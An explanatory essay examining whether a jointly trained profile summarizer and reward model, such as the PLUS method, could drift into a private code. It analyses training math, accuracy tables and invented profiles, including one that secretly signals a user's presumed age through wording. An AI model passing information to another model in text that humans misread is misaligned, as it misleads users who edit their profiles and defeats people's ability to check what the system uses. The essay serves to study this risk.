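# Do jointly trained summarizers and reward models drift into private codes?

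## Text profiles, reward models and what a private code would be

A text profile is a short written description of one person's tastes, which an AI system keeps and consults when it serves that person. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can write a profile from a user's past conversations, and a second model can read it to predict which answers the user will like. The model that writes the profile is called the summarizer, and the model that uses it is called the reader. Developers can build the two separately or train them together, so that each adapts to the other. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduced PLUS, a method that trains them together.

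A jointly trained profile is a message from one model to another, but the user should also be able to read, check and perhaps edit it. In its simplest form, the training objective rewards only correct predictions, so the words could come to carry a meaning for the reading model that no person would find in them. Such a private code would be a case of language drift, the tendency of a model's text to move away from human usage when the model is trained to succeed at a task. It would be a particularly awkward case because people value these profiles for being readable.

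### Preference pairs and the reward model

The data are preference pairs. A person asks a question, sees two answers and picks the one they prefer, and the pair records the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen answer is only the preferred one of the two, and both may be wrong.

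A reward model turns many such pairs into a general scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number where the original would output words. Given a question $x$ and an answer $y$, it returns a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is $e^{r}$, the formula becomes

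$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. This loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by three points, 0.69 when the two tie, and 3.05 when the chosen answer trails by three.

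This formula does not depend on who is asking. Suppose a fraction $q$ of users prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = q$. With an even split, the two scores are equal and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred by any user, even if each user is perfectly consistent. With an 80/20 split in favor of A, A scores about 1.4 points higher, so the model ranks the answers wrongly for every user in the minority. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help, because these scores already minimize the average loss.

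*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry model mistakenly treats differences between users as noise around a ranking on which everyone agrees. *MiCRo* (2025) calls the result systematic underfitting. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a harder obstacle, a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone, from a mixed population, are not enough to recover the hidden mix of preferences. Recovering it takes rankings of three or more answers.

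The usual remedy is to give the reward model some information about the user, $z$. The score becomes $r(x,y \mid z)$, so the model can rank the same two answers differently for different users. The system has to infer $z$ from something it can observe, such as past conversations. An account number could work in principle, but Nam and colleagues note that datasets often lack user identifiers, partly for privacy, and that a model fitted only to the users in its training data has trouble with new ones.

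### A user as a vector and a user as text

For a long time $z$ was nearly always a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. Nobody decides in advance what each number will represent, such as a liking for brevity, and it may represent nothing a person could name. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) object that the vector is opaque to the person it describes and tied to the model that produced it, so a film service's vector for a customer is useless to that customer's music service.

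Text seems to answer both complaints. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) made the fullest early case for it in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*. They proposed that recommender systems should represent a user by a summary short and clear enough for that user to review and edit. In one of their illustrations, a system infers from a handful of film ratings that the user dislikes romantic comedies. The user corrects this by explaining that they dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics, but are fine with more refined romantic comedies. A user could not make that correction to a vector. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes similar edits, such as deleting a dislike that the system inferred wrongly or adding an interest in horror films. Since any language model can process English, the user could also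 take the summary to another service.

These benefits are the main reason for using text. *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing such recommenders, names transparency and user control as the main intended benefit, ahead of accuracy. Nam and colleagues make a similar claim for jointly trained profiles, that the summaries could show users which parts of their past conversations the reward model prioritizes. For this to be true, the summaries must be readable, and the reward model must also use their sentences in roughly the sense a person would understand them.

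Radlinski and colleagues saw part of this difficulty and warned that user and system must interpret words consistently, since otherwise an honest edit could make the recommendations worse. They also said that small changes of wording should not change the results much. In a footnote, they mentioned an earlier system that showed users sentences but computed its recommendations from numerical weights that the sentences left out. Their own proposal therefore requires personalization to rest solely on the text. This requirement is not quite enough, because a system can rely solely on the text and still use it in a way that the user would not guess.

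### How a score can train a writer

Ordinary training shows a model the right text and adjusts the model to make that text more probable. This doesn't work for profiles because nobody has written the ideal description of each user. A profile's usefulness can be judged only after the profile is complete and the reader has made a prediction from it.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws one, so the same user history can produce many different profiles. The summarizer writes several, the reader uses each one to predict the user's choice, and each profile is scored by how good the prediction was. An update then makes the word choices in the higher-scoring profiles more probable and those in the lower-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with new users.

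The score is a single number for the whole profile, so it does not show which sentence helped or why. Training reinforces a phrase that happens to improve the reader's prediction just as it would reinforce an apt description.

Training of this kind can go visibly wrong. Lambert mentions models that repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their output with special characters after too much optimization against a reward. The common precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and to charge the trained model for moving away from it. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

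$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to a text $t$ and $Q(t)$ the probability that the reference gives to it. The value is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they part. It is not a true distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the answer.

A toy case with only two possible words shows the asymmetry. If the reference uses them 99% and 1% of the time and the trained model moves to 50/50, the divergence is about 1.6. If the reference starts at 50/50 and the trained model moves to 99/1, the divergence is only about 0.6. Taking up a word that the reference almost never uses therefore adds more divergence than settling on one of two ordinary words. A KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the score.

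The divergence formula compares only the probabilities of texts, so its value does not change if the reader starts to respond differently to the same words.

### The signalling game

David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* offers a model of this situation. Lewis asked how signals with no natural meaning acquire one, and answered with a two-player game. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone retell his best-known example, which comes from Longfellow's poem about the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British troops are coming, but Paul Revere, who must organize the defence, cannot. The sexton hangs one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Revere acts on the number he sees.

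"One if by land, two if by sea" works. So does the reverse, provided both men use it:

| | Revere takes one lantern as "land" | Revere takes one lantern as "sea" |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one lantern for "land" | both succeed | both fail |
| Sexton hangs one lantern for "sea" | both succeed only if Revere switches too: here both fail | both succeed |

The two codes are equally good. Each holds because neither man has a reason to change if the other doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats it as typical of accounts of convention that other options would have served equally well.

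*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the general form of the game, which has a set of states of the world, a set of messages and a set of acts. Both players get a reward of 1 when the receiver's act fits the state and 0 otherwise. A pair of strategies that always earns the reward is a signalling system. There are two such systems with two states and two messages, and $10!$, or 3,628,800, with ten of each. Much AI research on invented languages uses a version with pictures, which Brandizzi (2023) describes in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*. The sender sees a target image and sends a message, and the receiver has to pick the target from several images.

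A summarizer and a reward model fit this pattern closely. The user's history is the state, the profile is the message, the prediction is the act, and both models are rewarded when the prediction is right. Lepore and Stone point out that one lantern can mean either "the British are coming by land" or "prepare the land defences", and that the game doesn't determine which. Similarly, a sentence in a profile could work less as a description of a person than as an instruction to score certain answers higher.

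The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Lanterns start out meaningless, whereas two models that have already learned English start with a shared language, which should make English the natural code for them to settle on. But the user who will later read and edit the profile is not a player in the game, so the models can earn the full reward with a code that only they can decode.

### Three forms of private code

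A private code is a use of text, intentional or not, that gives the jointly trained reader information that a competent outside reader misses or understands differently. An outside reader is a person or model that understands ordinary language and took no part in the joint training.

Plain mistakes do not count as a private code. If the summarizer wrongly writes that someone likes long answers, and the reward model and a stranger both read the sentence literally, the profile is merely false. Inference is harder to classify. A reward model trained on data from thousands of users may have learned that people who enjoy chess problems also want terse explanations, and so get more out of "likes chess problems" than a stranger would. This technically meets the definition of a private code. The case is mild if the association holds among people, and worse if it exists only because the summarizer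 has started writing "chess" for users who want terse answers.

A private code can take different forms, which do different kinds of harm. Dana, an invented user, wants short answers with working code and dislikes any answer that opens with a warning. The three profiles below are also invented.

The crudest form is unreadable text:

> terse terse fn no-pre ;; 7 7 run warmless

Dana can immediately see that something is wrong. She cannot check the profile, and she can correct it only by replacing it with one she writes herself. Her version may work badly if the reward model has adapted to strings like this one and become worse at using plain English. The original would also be of little use to another company's assistant. Almost all the benefits of a readable profile are lost, but at least nobody would mistake this text for an explanation.

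Ordinary words with shifted meanings are more treacherous:

> The user enjoys poetic answers and respects tradition.

Suppose that during training, the reward model learns to associate "poetic" with a preference for short answers, and "respects tradition" with a preference for code without a warning. Dana's profile uses these terms, and the reward model predicts her choices well. Dana reads the profile, finds it absurd and replaces "poetic" with "brief". Her correction is accurate, but it may make the predictions worse, because the reward model relied on "poetic" to predict that she prefers short answers. Another user who loves poetry might approve the same profile and keep getting short answers full of code. If Dana takes the original profile to a different assistant, that assistant will interpret the words literally and write her verse.

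In the remaining form the text is fluent and true, and it carries something extra:

> This user likes short answers with working code. Opening warnings put them off.

Dana would agree with this profile. But suppose the summarizer begins with "This user" for people it predicts are under thirty and "The user" for everyone else, and the reward model has learned to score answers differently depending on the opening. Her presumed age then affects the answers she gets, through what looks like a stylistic choice. Information conveyed this way, outside the stated meaning of a supposedly readable text, is called leakage. Dana's edits to the stated preferences may still work as she expects, which would make her trust the profile more than she should. If she rewrites the whole profile in her own words, she may remove the signal or send a false one without knowing it existed. And if she asks the company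 to delete any reference to her age, an employee could search the profile and honestly report finding none, while the signal remains.

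## How a summarizer and a reward model are trained together

PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization) trains a summarizer and a reward model at the same time, on the same recorded choices. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) first described the method in *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries*, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published a revised version under a new title in 2026. Whether a private code could arise in PLUS depends on what the training does and does not reward.

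### One round of training

The material for one training example comes from a single user. Most of it is the context $c$, a list of the user's earlier preference pairs:

$$c = \{(s_A^1, s_B^1), (s_A^2, s_B^2), \dots, (s_A^m, s_B^m)\}.$$

Each $s$ is a question paired with one answer, and A marks the answer the user chose. Another pair from the same user, $(s_A, s_B)$, is the target. The summarizer reads the context but not the target, so it cannot record which target answer the user chose and has to write something about the user that will help with a question it has not seen.

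A round of training then runs as follows:

1. The summarizer $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, reads the context and samples a summary $z$.
2. The reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, reads the summary and scores both target answers.
3. The system works out how probable these scores make the user's actual choice. The logarithm of that probability is the summarizer's reward.
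4. An update to $\theta$ makes well-rewarded summaries more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.
5. An update to $\phi$ makes the users' actual choices more probable, given the summaries that the summarizer has just written.
6. The next batch of users goes through the same steps with both models slightly changed.

The reward in step 3 is

$$R(z) = \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(s_A \mid z) - r_\phi(s_B \mid z)\big).$$

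This is the reward model's own loss with the sign reversed, so the best possible value is zero.

Apart from a small penalty on the summarizer, both updates therefore raise a single quantity, the average of this reward over users and over the summaries that the summarizer might write:

$$J(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,s_A,\,s_B)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)} \Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(s_A \mid z) - r_\phi(s_B \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

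The reward model's scores change smoothly with its weights, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust them. The summarizer cannot be updated this way, because each word in a summary is a separate choice from a list, and no derivative passes back from the scores through those choices. PLUS instead trains the summarizer with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used form of the trial-and-error learning described earlier. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward that a summary of this user would normally earn. The advantage, $A$, is the actual reward minus this estimate.

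Suppose the summarizer writes two summaries of Dana, the invented user who wants short answers with working code. With "prefers brief answers with code", the reward model puts her chosen answer ahead by one point, for a reward of −0.31. With "likes thorough answers", it puts the chosen answer behind by half a point, for a reward of −0.97. If the critic expected −0.60, the advantages are +0.29 and −0.37, so the update makes the first summary more likely and the second less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each word, it maximizes

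$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the word's probability under the updated summarizer divided by its probability when the summarizer wrote it. Once a good word has become 1.2 times as likely, pushing it further brings no gain until the next batch. This limits the size of each step, but many steps can still add up to a large change.

The reward model then learns from the same two summaries. Its update raises the probability it assigns to Dana's real choice under both, including the misleading one. Training can therefore correct the error in two ways: the summarizer can stop writing "likes thorough answers" for people like Dana, or the reward model can stop treating the phrase as evidence that someone wants long answers. Training on other users whom the phrase does describe moves the reward model back towards the ordinary meaning, as long as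 the summarizer keeps using the phrase for them.

In the 2025 settings, the reward model's learning rate is $9 \times 10^{-6}$, eighteen times the summarizer's $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Learning rates alone do not show how fast each model changes when the models and their objectives differ, but there is no reason in these settings to think that the reward model stays fixed while the summarizer adapts to it.

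Nam and colleagues call updating both models at once the key challenge of their method. The reward for a given summary changes whenever the reward model changes, so the summarizer learns from a shifting standard, while the reward model has to interpret summaries in a style that may soon disappear. A related system, *POPI* (2025), also rewards its summarizer with the negative of the reader's loss, though its reader writes answers instead of scoring them.

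### What keeps the summaries in English

Both models start as general-purpose language models that already know English. The summarizer also gets a plain-English prompt, which on two of the three datasets is to write a short summary of the user's preferences to guide future answers, without dwelling on the topics of particular conversations. The reward model receives the summary inside a sentence that introduces it as a summary of the user's preferences. So the summaries are ordinary prose when training begins, and the question is what stops training from changing that.

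The equations for the loss and the reward contain no KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the original model. The table of training settings, however, lists one. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.001, and Nam and colleagues report that the smaller value worked well for two of their datasets, Pets and PRISM. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the words that the summarizer actually wrote, so the effective reward is

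$$R(z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid c)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the summarizer before training.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalty is much better suited to preventing unreadable text than to preventing small changes in wording. Suppose better summaries raise the reward model's accuracy from 60% to 69%, about the gain that PLUS achieved on one version of the UltraFeedback dataset, and suppose all its predictions are equally confident and well calibrated. The average reward then improves by about 0.054. At a weight of 0.01, that gain offsets the penalty for a divergence of about 5.4. This is far too little divergence to turn fifty words of English into gibberish, but it is enough for the summarizer to constantly use a phrase that the original model would have put into only one summary in 200. At a weight of 0.001, the same gain offsets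 the penalty for ten times as much divergence. The true figures depend on how confident the predictions are.

The length limit is an instruction in the prompt, which sets it at fewer than 50 words, or fewer than 100 for PRISM in the published version. The reward has no term for length, readability, truth, or agreement between the reward model and an outside reader. The method doesn't include a person or a second model to judge whether the summary makes sense.

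### Datasets and accuracy

Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on three data sources. Pets is a toy dataset in which every user likes either cats or dogs and chooses between statements about the two. In a harder version, the models train on choices about cats and dogs, and the test uses new users who choose between birds and rabbits.

UltraFeedback is a collection of questions with several AI-written answers to each, which GPT-4 rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In the version called P-2, each simulated user cares most about either helpfulness or honesty, and in P-4 each cares most about one of the four attributes. The test uses new contexts but the same kinds of user as in training.

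The PRISM dataset records conversations between 1,500 real people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Each participant had up to six conversations, some on any topic they liked and others on values or controversial subjects. Nam and colleagues trained on data from 1,000 of these participants and tested whether the reward model could predict choices in conversations left out of training.

The PLUS paper compares its method with several alternatives. BTL is the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, with no information about the user. DPL also lacks user information but predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. VPL turns the user's history into a vector, and ICL (in-context learning) puts the raw history into the reward model's prompt. "Untrained summaries" come from the same summarizer before any reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained to use them.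 The oracle is a reward model that is given the user's true preference, such as a sentence saying the user prefers cats. The true preferences in PRISM are unknown, so the oracle there is given the participants' own ratings of what matters to them.

The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The reward model is always Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, and the summarizer is a three-billion-parameter model from the same family.

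| Method | Pets | Pets, new animals | UltraFeedback P-2 | UltraFeedback P-4 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 44.1 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 52.7 | 59.8 |
| DPL | 46.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 61.8 |
| VPL | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 60.4 |
| ICL | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| Untrained summaries | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| PLUS | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 62.6 |

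The most striking result is on P-2, where giving the reward model the true preference (the oracle) raises accuracy from 58.1% to 69.0%. Untrained summaries achieve about a sixth of that gain, and PLUS achieves all of it. PLUS scores slightly higher than the oracle, but the difference means little because its accuracy varied by about 1.1 points across three training runs. Results were similar for larger reward models with three billion parameters. PLUS reached 69.85% with Qwen, against 68.95% for the oracle, and 66.90% with Meta's Llama, against 67.95%.

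On P-4, PLUS closes about half the gap between the ordinary reward model and the oracle, but only a little over a third with the larger reward models. Four kinds of user are harder to tell apart than two, and here the summaries clearly don't convey everything useful.

The gain nearly disappears with real people. On PRISM, PLUS beat untrained summaries by 1.6 points and DPL, which uses no information about the user, by 1.1. Even the participants' own ratings did not help much. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the dataset and the wide variety of its users and topics. The strongest evidence for joint training therefore comes from simulated users whose tastes differ in one or a few known ways.

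### Training only one side

To find out where the gain comes from, Nam and colleagues trained one of the two models while keeping the other fixed. They also tried summaries from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than their summarizer. All the other models in this comparison are from the Qwen family.

| Summarizer | Reward model | P-2 | P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 3B | Static, 0.5B | 53.45 | 49.50 |
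| Trained, 3B | Static, 1.5B | 52.10 | 50.10 |
| Trained, 3B | Static, 3B | 42.20 | 53.50 |
| Static, 3B | Trained, 0.5B | 59.90 | 56.40 |
| Static, 3B | Trained, 3B | 59.65 | 58.75 |
| GPT-4o | Trained, 3B | 59.30 | 60.80 |
| Trained, 3B | Trained, 0.5B | 69.40 | 61.80 |
| Trained, 3B | Trained, 3B | 69.85 | 62.45 |

Training the summarizer against a static reward model failed almost completely, with results near chance and in one case well below it. These results are not enough to show that joint training is necessary.

 

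The static reward models seem never to have learned the task. An ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on these choices without user information, scores 58.75% on P-2, while the static one scores 42.20%. Nam and colleagues do not say whether or how they trained the static models beforehand. If a reward model cannot tell good answers from bad ones, the summarizer cannot learn anything useful from its scores. These results therefore don't show how well a summarizer would do with a competent reward model that stays fixed.

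The static summarizer was GPT-4o, a stronger writer than the jointly trained summarizer. On P-2, a reward model scored 59.30% with GPT-4o's summaries, barely better than the 58.75% without a summary. Joint training with a reward model of the same size scored 69.85%, a lead of 10.55 points over GPT-4o. On P-4, the other dataset, the lead was only 1.65 points.

Changing the summarizer's input had little effect on the jointly trained pair's accuracy. When the context contained only the chosen answers, accuracy on P-2 fell from 69.4% to 68.3%. When the prompt listed the four attributes that users might care about, but not which one mattered to this user, accuracy rose to 70.25%.

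### Two explanations for the gain

The ten-point lead over GPT-4o's summaries on P-2 could come from a better choice of content. Users in P-2 differ in whether they put helpfulness or honesty first. The standard prompt mentions neither attribute, so a summarizer that has never received a reward has no information about this difference. GPT-4o might accurately report that someone likes clear, well-organized answers with examples, but that is true of both kinds of user. The rewards would train the PLUS summarizer to write instead that the user wants answers to admit uncertainty. Any competent reader could use that sentence, so the gain would be the kind the method is meant to produce.

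The lead could also come from a code the two models share. Since P-2 has only two kinds of user, a summary needs to convey just one distinction to match the oracle. Suppose the summarizer starts writing "clear explanations" for users who put honesty first and "detailed explanations" for those who put helpfulness first, and the reward model learns the association. Both phrases are fluent and may even be true, but an outside reader would miss the information that produces the correct predictions.

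GPT-4o could not take part in such an arrangement. The reward model learned to use GPT-4o's summaries, but GPT-4o received no reward and did not adjust its wording in return. The comparison therefore changes both whether the writer learns what matters and whether the writer and reader can develop their own use of words. Either would raise the probability of the users' actual choices, which is all that accuracy measures, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether one or both contributed.

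Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that reward models can become much more accurate by reading a user's raw history while largely ignoring the preferences it states. Access to the history raised one model's accuracy on its P-2 training data from 48.44% to 97.06%. But when the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that it described a user with the opposite tastes, only 14.05% of the models' initially correct predictions changed on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models use shortcuts, such as recognizing questions that the user had asked before. These models had no summarizer, and memorizing helps more on training data than on new data, so the result does not show that PLUS behaves in the same way.

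The Pets results are some evidence against a private code. PLUS reached 93.7% on animals that were not in its training data, so its summaries probably named or described the animal in words the reward model had learned in its earlier training. One arbitrary phrase for cat lovers and another for dog lovers would not have covered someone who likes rabbits. But summaries from the untrained summarizer already reached 85.8% on the new animals, and naming an animal is much easier than describing what someone values in an answer.

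On PRISM, PLUS summaries also helped GPT-4 models that were not part of the training, but joint training had added only 1.6 points on that dataset. The large gain from joint training is on P-2. Nam and colleagues print example summaries for Pets and PRISM but none for UltraFeedback.

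## Why the training objective permits a private code

Accuracy cannot show whether a summarizer is writing well-chosen descriptions or using a code it shares with the reward model, because the training objective rewards both equally. For any summarizer and reward model that use English in the ordinary way, there is another pair that scrambles the meanings of the same words and earns exactly the same reward.

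### The relabelling argument

Take a trained summarizer $\pi$ and reward model $r$, and choose any one-to-one mapping $f$ from summaries to summaries, so that every summary has a replacement and no two share one. Now build a second pair. The new summarizer writes $f(z)$ wherever the old one would have written $z$, and the new reward model undoes the mapping before it scores anything:

$$\pi'(f(z) \mid c) = \pi(z \mid c), \qquad r'(s \mid z) = r\big(s \mid f^{-1}(z)\big).$$

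The new reward model receives $f(z)$, recovers $z$ and gives the scores that the old one would have given. For every user, then,

$$\sum_{z} \pi'(z \mid c)\,\log\sigma\big(r'(s_A \mid z) - r'(s_B \mid z)\big) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid c)\,\log\sigma\big(r(s_A \mid z) - r(s_B \mid z)\big),$$

because the two sums contain the same terms in a different order. The joint objective $J$ averages this quantity over users, so its value is also the same. The argument assumes that both models are flexible enough to carry out the mapping, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

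The Pets dataset makes a convenient example, since half its users prefer cats and half prefer dogs. Suppose the summarizer writes either "The user prefers cats" or "The user prefers dogs", and the reward model gives statements about the named animal a three-point lead. Let $f$ swap the two sentences. For a user who loves cats, the possible combinations are:

| Summarizer | Reward model | Her profile | Probability given to her real choice | Loss |
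|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | prefers cats | 95% | 0.05 |
| Swapped | Swapped | prefers dogs | 95% | 0.05 |
| Swapped | Ordinary | prefers dogs | 5% | 3.05 |
| Ordinary | Swapped | prefers cats | 5% | 3.05 |

Nothing in the training objective favours the first row over the second. But if the cat lover opens her profile in the fully swapped system, sees that it says she prefers dogs, and corrects it, her profile then matches the last row. The reward model's estimate for her real choice drops from 95% to 5%, and the assistant starts favouring dogs because she truthfully said she likes cats.

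The loss doesn't reflect this failure because no user edits a profile during training. If users wrote one in ten training profiles in plain English, the swapped pair's average loss would rise to 0.35, which would break the tie. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries, but PLUS has no such step in training. In the example they print, the trained summary correctly describes a cat lover's interest in cats, so the swap did not happen there.

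The same symmetry causes trouble in cooperative games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that agents who learn together can settle arbitrary choices in any way, since relabelling equivalent states and actions leaves their reward unchanged. Agents from separate training runs may settle these choices differently and fail badly when they play together. A user who edits a profile is in much the same position as a partner from another run.

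*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem closely related to the profile problem. In the classifiers it examines, one part turns an image into supposedly readable concepts, and another predicts a label from those concepts. When both parts learn from the labels alone, maximizing the likelihood of the labels does not determine what the concepts mean.

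In one example, a model must say whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd, and odd followed by even. The model can get all of them right by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first. It then never identifies the digits themselves, and it fails on every pair where an even digit comes before an odd one.

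Bortolotti and colleagues would not count a consistent swap of cats and dogs as a failure, because their learned concepts have no names until somebody inspects them. Reordering the concepts does no harm as long as the second part of the model undoes it. But the words in a profile already have meanings that a user will rely on, so a similar swap there would mislead the user.

A code can also be less orderly than a swap. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) shows that even uniformly random messages can reach the best possible score in the game where a receiver must pick a target from several candidates, so inputs that share a message may have nothing else in common.

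### What the loss measures

The loss splits into two parts, which shows more exactly what training rewards. Let $Y$ be the user's choice, $x$ the question with its two answers, and $z$ the profile. Let $P(Y \mid x,z)$ be how often users with this profile really make that choice, and $Q(Y \mid x,z)$ the reader's prediction. The average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log Q(Y \mid x,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(Y \mid x,z)}{Q(Y \mid x,z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(Y \mid x,z)\big].$$

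The first term is the average KL divergence between the true frequencies and the reader's predictions. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the choice once the profile is known, written $H(Y \mid x,z)$. This equals the uncertainty without the profile, $H(Y \mid x)$, minus the information that the profile supplies, $I(Y; z \mid x)$. So

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)\big]}_{\text{reader's error}} + H(Y \mid x) - \underbrace{I(Y; z \mid x)}_{\text{information in the profile}}.$$

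*POPI* derives the same split for a reader that writes answers and calls the two parts "generator approximation error" and "summary informativeness". The middle term is a constant that neither model can change.

If cat lovers and dog lovers are equally common and perfectly consistent, the constant is 0.69 nats. A profile that always distinguishes the two groups carries 0.69 nats of information, which cancels the constant and leaves only the reader's error. That error is 0.05 if both models use the ordinary code or both use the swapped one. If only one model swaps, the profile still carries 0.69 nats of information, but the reader's error is 3.05.

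The information term depends only on which users get the same text and which get different texts, not on whether the profile is true. A profile that names the right animal for nine users in ten carries 0.37 nats of information, and so does one that names the wrong animal for nine in ten, because the reader can learn to predict the other animal. Ordinary meaning can affect the loss only through the reader's error, and a trainable reader can reduce that error by adapting to however the summarizer uses words.

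*POPI* adds that the two parts are linked, because the summarizer's wording also affects how well the reader does. The paper concedes that the objective alone does not rule out summaries tailored to the particular reader used in training.

### Why ordinary English has an advantage

Two pretrained models start with English in common, and a simple model shows how much this helps.

Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two words. The summarizer uses the words in their ordinary sense with probability $p$ and the wrong way round otherwise. The reader takes them in their ordinary sense with probability $q$. A prediction succeeds when both follow ordinary usage or both reverse it:

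$$S = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial p} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial q} = 2p - 1.$$

The derivatives show that training pushes the summarizer or the reader towards ordinary usage only if the other model already follows it more than half the time.

| Starting point | $p$ | $q$ | Success | Push on summarizer | Push on reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mostly use the words normally | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
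| Reader has no idea how to use them | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Reader leans slightly the wrong way | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Neither model has a lean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both mostly reverse them | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first row, each model moves the other towards plain English. This is the likely case for two pretrained models and a word like "cats", so training probably would not produce the full swap, even though the objective allows it.

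A reward model differs slightly because its pretrained part may already encode the meaning of "prefers cats" well while the new layer that turns this into a score is still untrained. For its predictions, $q$ then starts near one half, possibly slightly below. If both models learn at the same speed, this toy system ends in ordinary usage whenever $p + q > 1$. If the reader learns faster, the summarizer's starting lean carries more weight, and at four times the speed that lean counts double. An untrained scoring layer is therefore not much of a danger if the summarizer uses the phrase properly from the start.

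Nam and colleagues suggest that first training the reward model on the untrained summarizer's output might fix unstable training. On this analysis, it should also help preserve meaning, because the reward model would learn ordinary usage before the summarizer began to change.

The fourth row is more worrying. Agents that learn to communicate from scratch start in this position with every symbol because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains, their symbols have no prior meaning. Pretrained models can be in the same position with particular phrases. Ordinary English does not settle whether "clear explanations" or "detailed explanations" should stand for a user who puts honesty first. If the summarizer uses one of them slightly more often for such users, the reader can predict better by learning the association, which creates an incentive for the summarizer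 to strengthen it. Pretraining protects the meaning of words that already bear on the prediction, but it does much less to prevent new uses for words that don't.

A mild penalty may not remove a reversed code once it is established. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms (2008) analyses a game in which a correct act is worth 1 and the sender loses 0.3 for each "wrong" signal. The system that always uses the wrong signals is worse for the sender, but it is stable because a player who switches alone loses more than the penalty.

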